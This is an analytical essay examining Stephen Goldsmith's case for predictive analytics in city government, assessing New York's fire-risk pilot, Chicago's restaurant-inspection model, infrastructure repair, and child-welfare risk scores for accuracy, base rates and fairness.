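# Stephen Goldsmith on Predictive Analytics and Algorithms in City Services

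## Goldsmith's case for acting before problems occur

Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, teaches urban policy at Harvard and writes about how cities can use the records they already keep. According to his contributor page at Governing magazine, he was district attorney of Marion County, Indiana, from 1979 to 1990, served two terms as mayor, and then became deputy mayor for operations in New York City. At Harvard he directs Data-Smart City Solutions, a program that collects examples of local governments using data and publishes advice for officials. As mayor he pushed for competition in delivering city services. A City Journal review of *The Responsive City*, which he wrote with his Harvard colleague Susan Crawford, described his interest in data as a continuation of that effort.

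Since about 2011, Goldsmith has argued that a city should find and treat problems before they cause harm, an approach he calls preemptive government. The city should work out where a fire or a case of food poisoning is most likely and send staff there first.

Predictive analytics uses past data to estimate which cases are most likely to have a given outcome. Analysts look for features that were more common among past cases that ended badly than among the rest. A model then gives each new case, such as a building, business, street or family, a risk score that ranks it by estimated risk. How far staff can rely on the score depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that have the outcome. When the outcome is rare, most of the cases at the top of even a very good list will be false positives, cases that the model flagged as high risk but that do not have the predicted outcome.

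### From scarce inspectors to a ranked list

Goldsmith's argument begins with the gap between what residents ask for and what a city can pay for. In *Digital Transformation*, an essay for the free-market Manhattan Institute, Goldsmith (2014) called this "a permanent fact of life". If hiring will never close the gap, a city can still choose the order in which it does the work.

An agency that handles complaints as they arrive treats unequal problems as roughly equal. Michael Flowers, the lawyer who became New York's first data-analytics chief, complained in a Manhattan Institute article that building inspectors gave the Empire State Building and a small apartment building the same treatment. Goldsmith argues that the city often has the information to tell such cases apart, but in different offices. The finance department has a list of owners who are behind on their taxes and the buildings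 department has the complaints, but nobody has compared the two. *Big Data, Analytics and a New Era of Efficiency in Government*, the Data-Smart City Solutions essay in which Goldsmith introduced his Harvard program, includes the example of a buildings department that predicts which structures probably violate the code and focuses its limited inspector time on those.

So ranking buildings by risk should prevent more harm than visiting them in queue order, with the same staff. The harm that a visit prevents is the chance of harm without the visit, times how bad the harm would be, times the fraction of the danger that the visit removes. Visits made in queue order prevent an average amount of harm. Visits to the riskiest buildings prevent more than that, provided that they don't remove a smaller fraction of the danger than visits elsewhere. This condition matters more than Goldsmith allows.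 A building may rank high because its owner ignores orders and refuses to let inspectors in, and a visit there may then prevent less harm than a visit to a medium-risk building whose owner will fix the wiring.

Goldsmith does not think predictive analytics suits every city problem. He set out his conditions most fully in a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. In that paper, *Predictive Analytics*, Goldsmith, Crawford and Weinryb Grohsgal (2016) wrote that prediction works best where officials have a list of tasks and must decide which to do first. They added that sometimes an agency needs only to see another agency's records. Prediction requires agencies to share data, which they rarely do voluntarily, so a senior official has to push them. The data need not be perfect. Analysts should test the predictions on past data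 and then in the field, to see whether the new order of work is better than the old one (the paper's main example is Chicago's pilots). Staff should use the results to inform their judgment, not to replace it. The city also has to define the public value it wants as an outcome, such as less homelessness rather than more shelter beds.

The project Goldsmith used to launch the idea five years earlier had shared data and a push from senior leaders, but it was much weaker on field testing and choice of outcome.

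### The New York fire-risk pilot

Early on Monday, April 25, 2011, a fire at 2321 Prospect Avenue in the Bronx killed Christina Garcia, Juan Lopez and their 12-year-old son Christian. They lived on the top floor, which, City Limits reported, partitions had divided into several rooms. Goldsmith, who was deputy mayor at the time, tells the story in Governing's *The Coming Era of Preemptive Government*, the column that introduced his phrase. He dates the fire to April 24, while the New York State Senate dates it to the 25th. The column is undated, but he wrote it after the city announced the pilot it describes, and probably later in 2011, since it refers to "last April 24". The city announced the pilot in early June 2011, around the time of City Council Speaker Quinn's (2011) prepared remarks in *Access Denied*, dated June 7.

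City Hall asked the buildings department whether anyone had reported an illegal subdivision at the address. Someone had. The department said that it had tens of thousands of such complaints and was working through them as fast as it could. Goldsmith's response was to ask whether the city could predict which of these places was most likely to burn, and inspect those first. John Feinblatt, the mayor's chief policy adviser, led a pilot to try it, and Flowers guided the analysis. They settled on four risk factors:

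- an owner in financial distress, for example with a foreclosure or a tax lien;
- more than one complaint of illegal conversion;
- a multiple-family dwelling from before 1938, when the city substantially revised its building code;
- a neighborhood with low incomes, many immigrants and low employment.

According to the column, dwellings with all four were over 40 times more likely to have a fire. Further screening let the team target 225 dwellings over two weeks. Joint teams of building and fire inspectors achieved a "near-100-percent enforcement rate". Where they found fire-prone conditions, they issued vacate orders, which require everyone to leave.

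Accounts from June 2011 do not fit those numbers. In its report on the announcement, quoted by CityRealty, the *New York Times* wrote that the city had analyzed 225 complaints from the previous two weeks and identified 16 high-risk apartments. The city ordered the residents of six to leave and cited four buildings for violations. So 225 was apparently the number of complaints the analysts started with, and at most ten of the 16 cases, or 63 percent, led to enforcement. Goldsmith's column does not define an enforcement rate, but he may have been thinking of how often inspectors gained entry, which is the closest figure to his. They got into 93 percent of apartments when firefighters came along, compared with about half before.

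How often inspections found something serious is better evidence for the ranking. The Habitat Group's *Bloomberg Unveils New Approach to Target Illegal Conversions* (2011), a summary of the mayor's statement, reports that about 40 percent of the buildings that met the criteria were illegal conversions that the city needed to vacate, thirteen times the citywide average of 3 percent. But the 40 percent is presumably six apartments out of 16, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 61 percent. The baseline is also uncertain, because the Living Library repeats, from a 2013 book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, a figure of 13 percent for inspections that led to vacate orders under the old methods.

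The city also changed two things at once, reordering the complaints and sending firefighters to the door. Goldsmith and colleagues note that slumlords and residents responded more often to a fire official in uniform than to a building inspector. If the baselines count visits on which nobody opened the door, then raising entry from 50 to 93 percent would by itself lift a vacate rate of 3 percent to about 6, and one of 13 percent to about 24. The ranking would still account for most of the improvement over the lower baseline, but 16 cases are too few to show that it added anything over the higher one. The city had also achieved a high hit rate without any model the year before, when Buildings Department inspectors posed as prospective tenants. CBS News' *NYC Probe Finds Dozens Of Illegal Apartments* reported dangerous conditions in 54 of the 62 apartments they visited.

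Lack of access was also part of the problem on Prospect Avenue. The city had ordered the tenants out in 2009, according to Insurance Journal (2011), but inspectors who returned to check could not get in. On April 14, 2011, a caller complained that people were living there in illegal single rooms, and no inspector had responded when the building burned eleven days later. Goldsmith's argument for acting early has merit here. The property had gone through foreclosure and drawn several complaints, so it would probably have ranked high, and under the new procedure (a fresh list every week, an inspection within 48 hours) a team would have reached the door by about April 23. It is less clear that anyone would have let them in. If not, the team would have needed a warrant, which a judge grants only on evidence.

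The New York City Comptroller's *Follow-up Audit Report on the Queens Quality of Life Unit* (2013) shows the scale of that difficulty. The unit handles illegal conversions in Queens, the borough with the most complaints. In the year to June 2011, it had about six field inspectors for 6,994 properties. They failed to get into 80 percent of them, up from 39 percent three years earlier. The audit year ended just as the pilot began, so these figures do not measure the pilot's effect.

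Goldsmith wanted to predict where illegal conversions "are likely to be found". Flowers wanted this too, and objected in Computerwoche's *How Big Data Save Lives in New York City* that the city was sending its resources to complaints rather than to dangerous conditions. But the pilot's model only ranked complaints, so it left out buildings that nobody had reported. WNYC's *Illegal Apartment Conversions* describes one such building in the Bronx, which the city evacuated. It had multiple violations on record but no complaint about illegal housing.

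### What a fortyfold risk amounts to

Goldsmith's most striking number, the fortyfold risk, is hard to interpret from the column alone. He does not say whether the comparison is with all dwellings in the city or only with others that had drawn conversion complaints, and he gives no base rate. He also does not say whether the analysts tested the four factors on fires they had not used to find them, the usual guard against mistaking a coincidence in old data for a pattern.

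The figures in this hypothetical example are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from New York. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 ordinary dwellings has a serious fire in a given year. At forty times that rate, 1 in 50 dwellings with all four risk factors would have one, so 98 percent of the list would be false positives for fire. The ranking would still help greatly, because inspectors choosing ordinary dwellings at random would have to visit 2,000 to reach one that was going to burn. At the same 1-in-50 rate, the pilot's 16 high-risk apartments would have had about a third of a fire a year between them, and emptying six would have prevented roughly one fire every eight years.

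The inspections of the other 49 were still worthwhile, because a false positive for fire can be a terrible place to live, with a blocked exit or a stove wedged among flammable belongings. But the example shows why an enforcement rate does not measure how many fires were prevented. The rate counts what inspectors did after they arrived, so a team could raise it to 100 percent by citing every building it entered, including those that would never have burned. Goldsmith makes the same complaint about city statistics in the column, writing that they "tend to measure activity more than outcomes".

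Measuring the outcome would mean comparing fires in dwellings that got a fast joint inspection with fires in equally risky dwellings that stayed in the ordinary queue. If inspection halved the risk in the example, from 2 percent a year to 1, a conventional trial would need about 2,300 dwellings in each group and a year of follow-up. At the pilot's pace of 16 dwellings every two weeks, finding enough for both groups would take the city about eleven years. Few officials would want to defend leaving half of the high-risk dwellings in the queue for the sake of a comparison. A city could learn something from cruder evidence, such as fire records for flagged buildings before and after the program began, but no evaluation of the model's effect on fires or deaths appears to exist. Flowers's own accounts concern targeting. He told Computerwoche that illegal conversions have far more fires per property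 than other buildings and injure more firefighters. That is a good reason to inspect them, but it doesn't show how much the inspections achieved.

### Who gains safety and who loses a home

There are two versions of the neighborhood factor. Goldsmith's column lists low-income, high-immigrant, low-employment neighborhoods. The city's public list, as CityRealty quotes it from the *Times*, has areas "with a history of dangerous fires". The two may well cover many of the same streets, but the city's version is based on where fires have happened and Goldsmith's on who lives there. Under Goldsmith's version, two buildings of the same age, with the same debts and complaints, would get different priority for inspection if their neighbors' incomes and birthplaces differed.

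Goldsmith anticipates one objection, the comparison with *Minority Report*, the film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He answers that the film relies on psychics, while New York uses real data. This doesn't address people's discomfort with punishing someone for something that has not happened, however good the forecast. A better defense of the pilot is that the conversions were already illegal, and an inspector had to see the place before the city ordered anyone to leave.

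Tenants, though, have to move when the city orders them out, even though they are among those who gain the most from an inspection, along with their neighbors and firefighters, because a fire could kill them. Sally Dunford, who encountered such cases at a Bronx housing organization, told City Limits that people would rather squeeze into a subdivided apartment than go to a shelter, and that she had seen tenants return to a building immediately after the city ordered them out. The New York City Comptroller found that the Queens unit did not consistently go back within about 30 days to check. A family that moves to another subdivided apartment still faces the same risk, so the number of people sleeping behind partitions doesn't change even though the first building drops off the list. On the hypothetical figures above, the city would have to empty 50 dwellings to prevent one fire a year, before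 accounting for where those households went.

City Hall knew this. Its procedure told the joint teams to ask the housing department, before ordering everyone out, whether the owner could fix the problem or whether part of the building could stay open. The buildings department later issued fewer vacate orders for illegal conversions, down from 1,032 in 2012 to 630 in 2015, according to Honan (2016), in *Number of Illegally Converted Apartments Busted by City Plummets Since 2012*. A spokesman attributed the drop partly to the retirement of experienced inspectors and partly to a preference for getting owners to correct conditions without evicting anyone. If vacate orders are counted as results, the department's output fell by 39 percent, but tenants may have been better off if the repairs were made.

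The old complaint queue doesn't treat everyone alike either. The New York City Comptroller's 2025 *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings' Enforcement* found that the department still relied almost exclusively on complaints through 311, the city's non-emergency line. It also examined one- and two-family homes with penalties of $20,000 or more. Seven of the ten districts with the most such homes had household incomes below the citywide median. The department replied that it enforces the code without bias toward any community or income level. Complaints are therefore not a neutral standard for judging whether a risk model is unfair, and a city that dropped the neighborhood factor and went back to the queue might well send inspectors to many of the same blocks.

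Goldsmith's column also suggests a way out of this bind for some tenants. If the analysis shows that certain illegal conversions carry little risk of fire, he writes, perhaps a city so short of housing should change its rules to allow them. Officials could use the same ranking that sends inspectors to the worst buildings to decide which ones to leave alone or help into compliance. More than a decade later, City of New York's *Adams Administration Publishes New Proposed Rules For Legalizing Basement and Cellar Apartments* set out a version of this idea, a pilot program under which small homeowners could bring illegal basement units up to standard while the tenants stayed.

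## How predictions direct inspections and infrastructure repair

Chicago's restaurant inspection model is much better documented than the New York fire-risk pilot. Chicago published the code and most of the data, so outside researchers could rerun the model and see which predictors contributed most to its predictions.

### From inspection records to a ranked list

Chicago has about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food establishments, or over 400 establishments each. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, inspectors find at least one critical violation in about 15 percent of inspections. These are serious breaches of the food code, often involving temperature control, and an establishment that has one fails the inspection and must fix the problem. Most establishments get a routine visit once or twice a year, so a refrigerator can stay too warm for months.

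To decide which restaurants to inspect first, city analysts and volunteers from the insurer Allstate began with 17,075 past inspections. For each one, they had the result and possible predictors: earlier violations, the time since the last inspection, the age of the business, its alcohol and tobacco licenses, the weather, nearby burglaries and sanitation complaints, and the inspector. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a restaurant, and converts the total z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−z). A weight of w multiplies the odds of a violation (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) by e^w. For example, a critical or serious violation at the last visit had a weight between 0.3 and 0.43, which would raise a 15 percent chance to about 20 percent.

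That probability is the restaurant's risk score, and the new list ranks restaurants from the highest score to the lowest. Gerrin Cheek Butler, the city's director of food protection, said in PBS's *Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media* that she assigns the restaurants with higher scores first.

### What "seven days sooner" means

The city tested the list on inspections that the analysts had not used to build the model. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their normal order and found critical violations at 258. Afterwards, the analysts scored the same establishments and re-sorted the visits. Inspectors had found 141 of the 258, or 55 percent, in the first month. In the re-sorted order, 178 of them, or 69 percent, would have fallen in the first half of the visits, and inspectors would have found the violations about seven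 and a half days earlier on average.

The gain is therefore that inspectors find violations earlier on average. Suppose an inspector visits ten restaurants, one a day, and finds violations on days 3, 6 and 9, an average of day 6. If a better order moves those three restaurants to days 1, 3 and 5, the average falls to day 3, but the inspector still finds three violations. In a test like Chicago's, the number of violations can't change because the analysts are reordering visits whose results they already know.

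No inspector followed the new order during Chicago's test of its food inspection model, as Sean Thornton explains in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting*. Other accounts are less clear. Goldsmith, in *Chicago’s Data-Powered Recipe for Food Safety*, wrote that the city ran a simulation "and then used this forecast to allocate inspections", and that this trial method sped up discovery by seven days. The seven days are an estimate of what would have happened in the fall of 2014. Goldsmith may have been thinking of what came next, since the city did adopt the model, which it announced in City of Chicago's *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (2015). Tom Schenk, who led the project as Chicago's chief data officer, calls it a "citywide experiment" on his project page, *Food Inspections*, and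 writes that inspectors found violations 25 percent faster. That figure is the relative rise in the share of violations that fell in the first half of the visits, from 55 to 69 percent.

The model's gain of about a week was roughly a third of what a perfect list would have achieved. With equal numbers of visits each day, a perfect list would have put all 258 violations in the first nine or ten days and brought the average forward by a little over three weeks. The model did not help in every case. In *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) report an average gain of 7.4 days with a standard deviation of 25. If the changes followed a bell curve, the new order would have delayed nearly four in ten of the discoveries.

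The simulation also assumes that a violation found on October 20 already existed on September 5. Kannan and colleagues doubt this, especially for violations of temperature rules, which inspectors find more often in the summer. An inspector who comes early may see a working refrigerator that breaks down a week later.

Even if the seven-day figure is right, the city may not gain seven days in every round of inspections. If the same restaurants top the list each time, inspectors return to each of them only as often as before, and a refrigerator that breaks between visits stays broken just as long. The gain lasts only if the list reflects changes in risk from one round to the next or inspectors visit risky restaurants more often.

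The second of these may have happened by accident. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Chicago Department of Public Health Food Establishment Inspections* (2016) concluded that the department was "seriously understaffed" for the routine inspections that the law requires. The office found that in 2015 only 43.9 percent of high-risk establishments, a category that includes restaurants in general, got their two required visits. When a department can't finish its list, restaurants with high scores may get extra visits while those with low scores miss some of theirs. Ranking could then be more useful than the simulation suggests, because inspectors might find more violations as well as finding them sooner, but a wrong score would also do more damage.

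### The influence of individual inspectors

The largest weights in the model were for the inspectors. To protect their identities, the city had sorted them into six groups named after colors. Inspectors in the purple group cited critical violations on 41 percent of their visits in the training data, and those in the brown group on 2.4 percent. The purple group's weight was 1.555 and the brown group's was −1.306, so the predicted odds of a violation were about 17 times higher for a restaurant with a purple inspector than for an otherwise identical one with a brown inspector. A restaurant's own record affected its score far less, since a critical or serious violation at the last visit multiplied the odds by about 1.5 at most.

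Kannan and colleagues interpret the label as referring to whoever made the previous visit. In the 2014 test, the model ranked all 99 restaurants last visited by a purple inspector among the first 234 of 1,637. The researchers consider this unfair to restaurants, which don't choose their inspectors. The ranking did have predictive value, since 43 of the 99 received a critical citation, nearly three times the overall rate. But it is unclear whether the model was predicting dangerous kitchens or strict inspectors.

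*Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) looked at restaurants that inspectors from different groups had visited at different times. On those visits, too, the purple group cited critical violations 40 percent of the time and the brown group 2.5 percent, so most of the difference came from the inspectors. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean carelessness, because an inspector can get the owner to fix a problem on the spot. Some of the seven-day improvement is therefore probably illusory, because scheduling strict inspectors' visits earlier brings citations forward even if their restaurants are no more dangerous than anyone else's.

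The schedule might not even be possible. Singh and colleagues take the inspector label to mean whoever makes the visit being scheduled, and the city's list of predictors supports that reading because it includes "inspector assigned". If so, the purple group would have had to fit two months of visits into about nine days while most other inspectors waited.

Inspectors work in particular parts of the city, so the ranking also treated districts differently. Purple inspectors worked mainly in the north and center, and brown inspectors mostly in the northwest, west and southwest. Singh and colleagues simulated the ranked order over 16 periods of 60 days and compared Chicago's nine regions. All nine had discovery times close to the average under the normal schedule, but under the ranked one, four were faster than average and five were slower, two of them by at least ten days. If the citywide average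 fell by about a week, people in those two regions were worse off than before. Singh and colleagues found only small differences by race or income, but they caution that their method, which links each restaurant to the people living nearby, may measure these differences poorly.

Kannan and colleagues recommended dropping the inspector from the model. Singh and colleagues tried this, and it helped less than one might expect, because the remaining predictors partly reveal which inspector covers an area. Keeping the model unchanged and using it only to reorder visits within each inspector group worked better. This almost removed the gaps between groups and narrowed those between regions, though it was somewhat slower. It is also easier to run, since each group makes the same number of visits each day as before. A city copying Chicago's code should probably start with this method.

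### Results in use

Kannan and colleagues could not tell whether inspectors found violations sooner after the department began actually using the list, in January 2015 by their account. They reasoned that if routine visits were catching problems earlier, inspectors responding to complaints should find fewer, but citation rates rose for both kinds of visit. City staff told them that changes to the inspection program, made after feedback from the state health department, could explain the rise. It is also unclear how much illness is prevented by finding violations a week earlier. Goldsmith wrote that diners were "that much less likely" to fall ill, but the research that Singh and colleagues review is divided on whether inspection results predict outbreaks. A study in the Seattle area found that they do, and one in Miami-Dade County found no connection.

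A newer test left the inspector out of the prediction. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, ranked establishments in Santa Clara County, California, by their last inspection score, giving it less weight as it aged. The average time to find a major violation fell from 330 days to 261. However, the two averages describe different sets of violations, because the ranked schedule covered only 30 percent of establishments and caught 49 percent of the violations, while the ordinary schedule covered every establishment and caught 90 percent. The 69-day gain therefore can't be compared with Chicago's seven-day gain.

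The ranking also missed all eight of the vermin closures that Bhat and colleagues examined. When they added online reviews posted since the last inspection, they could flag seven of the eight, on average 117 days before the closure. But their method also flagged two of the handful of comparison restaurants. Vermin closures are rare, so if the method flagged ordinary restaurants across the county at a similar rate, nearly all the flags would be false positives.

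### Rat baiting

Chicago's first pilot, on rats, had a better design than the restaurant test because field crews used the new lists. Goldsmith and colleagues describe how city analysts searched about 500 types of 311 call and found 31 that tended to come before rat infestations. The analysts mapped where these calls suggested infestations were likely and showed the map to Josie Cruz, who ran rodent control. Her crews already planned to visit 80 percent of the sites. This overlap gave her confidence in the method, but only the other 20 percent could improve on her existing plans.

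One group of baiters then worked from the usual lists and another from the analysts' new ones. A crew using the new lists went to a house that had drawn complaints about other problems, such as garbage, but never about rats, and found the largest infestation the department had ever seen. Goldsmith and colleagues do not report how the two groups' results compared. The main benefit Thornton gives in the Data-Smart City Solutions article is that staff spent 20 percent more time baiting and less time working out where to bait, which is a measure of staff time and not of the number of rats.

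### Repairing things before they break

Roads, pipes and escalators mostly wear out gradually, and a city can measure the wear. They suit prediction better than kitchens do in that respect. In predictive repair, a sensor or camera records the condition of the equipment, and analysts use past failures to estimate how likely it is to break before the next check. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system issues a work order.

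Most of the difficulty is in setting the threshold for repairs. An early repair pays for itself when it costs less than the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of failure. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *From Reactive to Preventive*, a podcast that Goldsmith hosts, former Boston public works commissioner Mike Dennehy said a neglected problem could cost five to ten times as much three or four years later. At five times the cost, it makes sense to fix any defect with more than a 1 in 5 chance of getting that bad. At ten times, the threshold drops to 1 in 10, and crews will fix many more things that would have lasted. Dennehy now works for CYVL, a company that sells street scans to cities, so his multiples are best treated as a rule of thumb. If more repairs meet the threshold than crews can handle, the city still has to rank them.

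Goldsmith and colleagues cite the London Underground, whose staff collected data on equipment failures, found the warning signs that came before them, and identified escalator parts that needed replacing. The share of repairs that worked on the first visit rose from 50 to 70 percent. If later visits succeeded at the same rates, the average repair would take about 1.4 visits instead of 2, which would save a lot of labor. But the first-visit rate measures how well crews fixed equipment, not how many breakdowns they prevented.

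Goldsmith's more recent examples mix prediction with detection. In Deloitte's *How AI in government can turn city data into better services* (2026), he hopes that vibration sensors and cameras will let parks departments "anticipate the broken bench, the light out, the broken slide". Detecting a dead light is useful but much easier than predicting that it will fail. His pothole example, in Data-Smart City Solutions' *The 100th Episode Mailbag!*, is closer to prediction. He wants cities to examine conditions underground before the surface breaks. He also wants crew supervisors to be able to ask in ordinary language why a few locations produce most of the potholes, and whether drainage or the maintenance schedule is to blame.

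Repeated scans could supply some of the data. Daniel Pelaez, who runs CYVL, said on the podcast with Dennehy that manual inspection is so slow that the guidance for cities is to survey a tenth of their roads and extrapolate. Cameras and 3D mapping can cover the same street repeatedly and show whether a hairline crack is widening.

Goldsmith told Deloitte that cities have "barely scratched the surface". He partly blames how they buy things. A bridge with built-in sensors costs more to build, so it tends to lose to a cheaper bid, even if the sensors would save money on maintenance. He would have cities compare the cost of building and maintaining the bridge over 20 years.

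### Cameras on city trucks

Cleveland and Dallas have put cameras on trash trucks and other city vehicles, which already drive down every street. Goldsmith says in the Data-Smart City Solutions mailbag episode that AI can compare the images with the city code and pick out graffiti or an abandoned car. The city can then send a violation notice or, as he prefers, a reminder.

According to the City of Dallas, cameras mounted on the sides of trash trucks take still photos of the curb line from the public right-of-way and blur faces and license plates. Software checks the photos for debris piles and illegal dumping, and the Tribune News Service reports that people in the code compliance office review the results. The council approved $850,000 for cameras on 50 trucks, or $17,000 a truck. In People Newspapers' *AI Trash Trucks Spill the Dirt on City Code Violations*, the director of code compliance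 reports that pilot cameras caught nearly 3,000 violations in a few days.

The figure of 3,000 shows how easy detection has become, but not how many of those cases would have been confirmed on review or how many the city already knew about. The shortage that Goldsmith began with has also shifted from searching to reviewing. Dallas no longer needs staff to drive around looking for overgrown lots, but someone has to check thousands of images and decide which ones matter.

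### Residents who do not call 311

Trucks have a clear advantage over complaints because they pass the homes of people who never call the city. Suppose two neighborhoods have 100 potholes each, and residents report 60 in the first and 20 in the second. A model trained on those calls will estimate that the first neighborhood has three times as many potholes, and crews will go there. Testing the model on later calls won't reveal the mistake, because they will have the same difference in reporting. Chicago's rat model relied on 311 calls alone, so it could identify a house with no rat complaints only from complaints about other problems.

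To measure gaps in 311 reporting, a city needs a count of problems that doesn't depend on residents' reports. Khahlil Louisy, an economist who directs the Public Innovation Institute, compared 311 reports in Boston with problems that CYVL's cameras had detected. He told Goldsmith on the Data-Smart City Solutions podcast that neighborhoods with close ties to city government reported more and typically got a larger share of resources. Lower-income neighborhoods, many with large minority or immigrant populations, reported less, and the cameras detected damage there that residents had not reported. Some of the difference may arise because cameras also record hairline cracks that few people in any neighborhood would report.

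In the Data-Smart City Solutions mailbag episode, Goldsmith now acknowledges that some people do not call 311 because of language barriers, because they don't know the system, or because they are afraid to deal with City Hall. He suggests that cities also use anonymized social media posts, polls and sensors, such as those that measure air quality. Of these, a poll is the best way to find out what people want in neighborhoods that rarely call 311, provided that it reaches them in their own languages, but it won't locate a particular pothole. Social media also misses residents who don't post. Louisy would combine citizen reports, cameras and outside data, but would first check the cameras against an agreed standard, since even two trained surveyors can disagree about the same spot.

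The street-level tools cannot detect conditions indoors, so they would not have found the partitioned apartments that New York was looking for. Using cameras to make up for missing complaints also carries a risk. A family that avoids City Hall out of fear may welcome a road repair it didn't request, but not a fine based on a truck's photographs of its yard. Especially in neighborhoods where residents fear contacting the city, Goldsmith's reminder notices would be a better first step than tickets.

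## Predicting risks to children and public health

A mistaken risk score does more damage when it describes a family instead of a building. The owner of a clean restaurant loses an hour or two to an unnecessary inspection. When parents are investigated for neglect, a caseworker enters their home, talks to their children and calls the teachers, and in the worst cases a court puts the children in foster care. The data is also more private, since it can include jail and mental health records. The outcomes that officials most want to prevent, such as a child's death, are much rarer than critical violations in Chicago's kitchens, so a larger share of flags will be false positives.

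### What Goldsmith has endorsed

At a University of Pennsylvania workshop in 2017, Goldsmith presented Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as an example for other governments. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, had begun using a risk score in 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. According to The Regulatory Review's *How Machine Learning Can Improve Public Sector Services*, he argued that too many governments have outdated attitudes about data. He said public servants could focus on improving people's lives if machine learning took over routine tasks and performance monitoring.

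Dennis Culhane, a social policy professor at the university, made the workshop's claims about accuracy. He said that four in five child deaths had occurred among children whose reports staff had screened out without an investigation, and that early analysis showed far fewer false positives with the tool. The four-in-five figure is weaker evidence of human error than it sounds, because if investigations protect children, deaths will be more common among those who didn't get one, even when staff choose well.

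In their 2016 paper, Goldsmith and colleagues gave a different reason for using data in child welfare. Experienced workers learn to match children with the right services, but they can't easily pass on this skill, and the agency loses it when they leave.

The example from Indiana fits badly with the paper's rule that predictions should inform staff judgment, not replace it. Indiana had 7.7 infant deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 7 nationally, and made infant mortality the first problem for its new Management and Performance Hub, which linked records from health, family, employment and other agencies. A caseworker would be able to compare a family with past and present at-risk families and get an estimate of the danger to a child. Paul Baltzell, the state's chief information officer, said that if the algorithm showed that "this child has an 80 percent chance of something really bad happening",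 then "you need to remove him right now."

Goldsmith and colleagues quote this without objection, although Baltzell goes straight from the score to the decision. His figure of 80 percent is also implausible for infant mortality. At 7.7 deaths per 1,000 births, a baby at ten times the average risk would have about an 8 percent chance of dying, and reaching 80 percent would take about a hundred times the average. So "something really bad" must cover much more than death, and a caseworker would need to know what it covers. The correlates Goldsmith and colleagues list are poor nutrition, unsuitable housing and lack of health care, which are mostly reasons to help a family rather than break it up. They describe the Hub as it was about to start work, so they report no effect on infant deaths.

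Baltzell's view was unusual, at least among people who worked in child welfare. In *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, a review for the federal health department, Teixeira and Boyas (2017) found no agency staff who thought decisions should be automatic. Some agencies worried that risk scores would make workers more cautious and increase the number of children in foster care if there weren't enough services to offer families instead.

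### How the Allegheny tool works

The process begins when someone, such as a preschool teacher or neighbor, calls the county's hotline. Alex Jutca, who leads analytics at the county's human services department, said in Statecraft's *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare* that the county gets about 15,000 reports a year and investigates roughly half.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that state staff first separate reports of abuse, as Pennsylvania law defines it, from the rest. The county must investigate every abuse report, so the score does not affect that decision. The other reports mostly allege neglect, and for these a county worker known as a call screener recommends whether to investigate.

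The screener reads the allegations and looks at the family's history in a data warehouse that links county records. Then the screener runs the tool, which estimates the chance that a court will order each child's removal from the home within two years if the county investigates. The tool uses data on everyone named in the report, including parents and alleged perpetrators. The data include earlier reports to the agency, court and jail records, contact with other county services, and details from the child's birth record, but not race. The screener sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest of any child in the home.

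If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, the screener gets a high-risk notice instead of the number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves screening the report out. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the tool recommends against investigating, but the screener can go ahead anyway. In all other cases, the tool makes no recommendation. The investigators who visit the home don't see the score.

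Jutca gave examples of when staff should depart from it. A teenager may score high because he is likely to end up on juvenile probation, even though there is no sign of maltreatment at home. In another case, a family with almost no history may face a very serious allegation.

The tool predicts removal rather than harm itself. Removals are easier to count, because much abuse is never discovered, but they depend on decisions by caseworkers and judges. The tool's data also come largely from public services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, raise the concern that this could disadvantage people who have turned to the government for help. Parents who pay for private therapy or addiction treatment probably have fewer records in a county database.

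### How many flags would be right

Suppose a county receives reports about 10,000 children, 200 of whom will later suffer serious harm. A hypothetical model flags 80 percent of those 200 and 10 percent of the other 9,800. That makes 160 correct flags and 980 false positives, so only about 14 percent of the flags are correct.

Whether 14 percent is good enough depends on what the agency does when a child is flagged. If it sends an investigator to each flagged child, 1,140 visits reach 160 of the 200 children in danger, while 1,140 random visits would reach about 23. An agency that already investigates half of its reports could make all of these visits. If it instead took every flagged child into care, it would separate 980 children from their families by mistake and still miss the other 40 in danger.

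For 80 percent of the flags to be right, as in Baltzell's example, the model could wrongly flag at most 40 of the 9,800 children instead of 980. Its error rate among the 9,800 would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.4 percent.

Real tools fall far short of that. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where the top score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance of removal within two years. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) reported a 35 percent chance for the same score in Douglas County, Colorado. Most children with the top score therefore stay out of foster care for those two years. If an agency removed these children because of their scores, the model would look more accurate than it was, because removal is the outcome it predicts.

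### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Black residents are 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population, but about half of the reports to its child protection system involve a Black child. In 2022 an Associated Press investigation reported concerns that the county's predictive tool could harden such disparities.

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with the results of relying on the score alone. Relying on the score alone would have sent 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children to investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who had the score sent 50.2 percent of Black children and 43.1 percent of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

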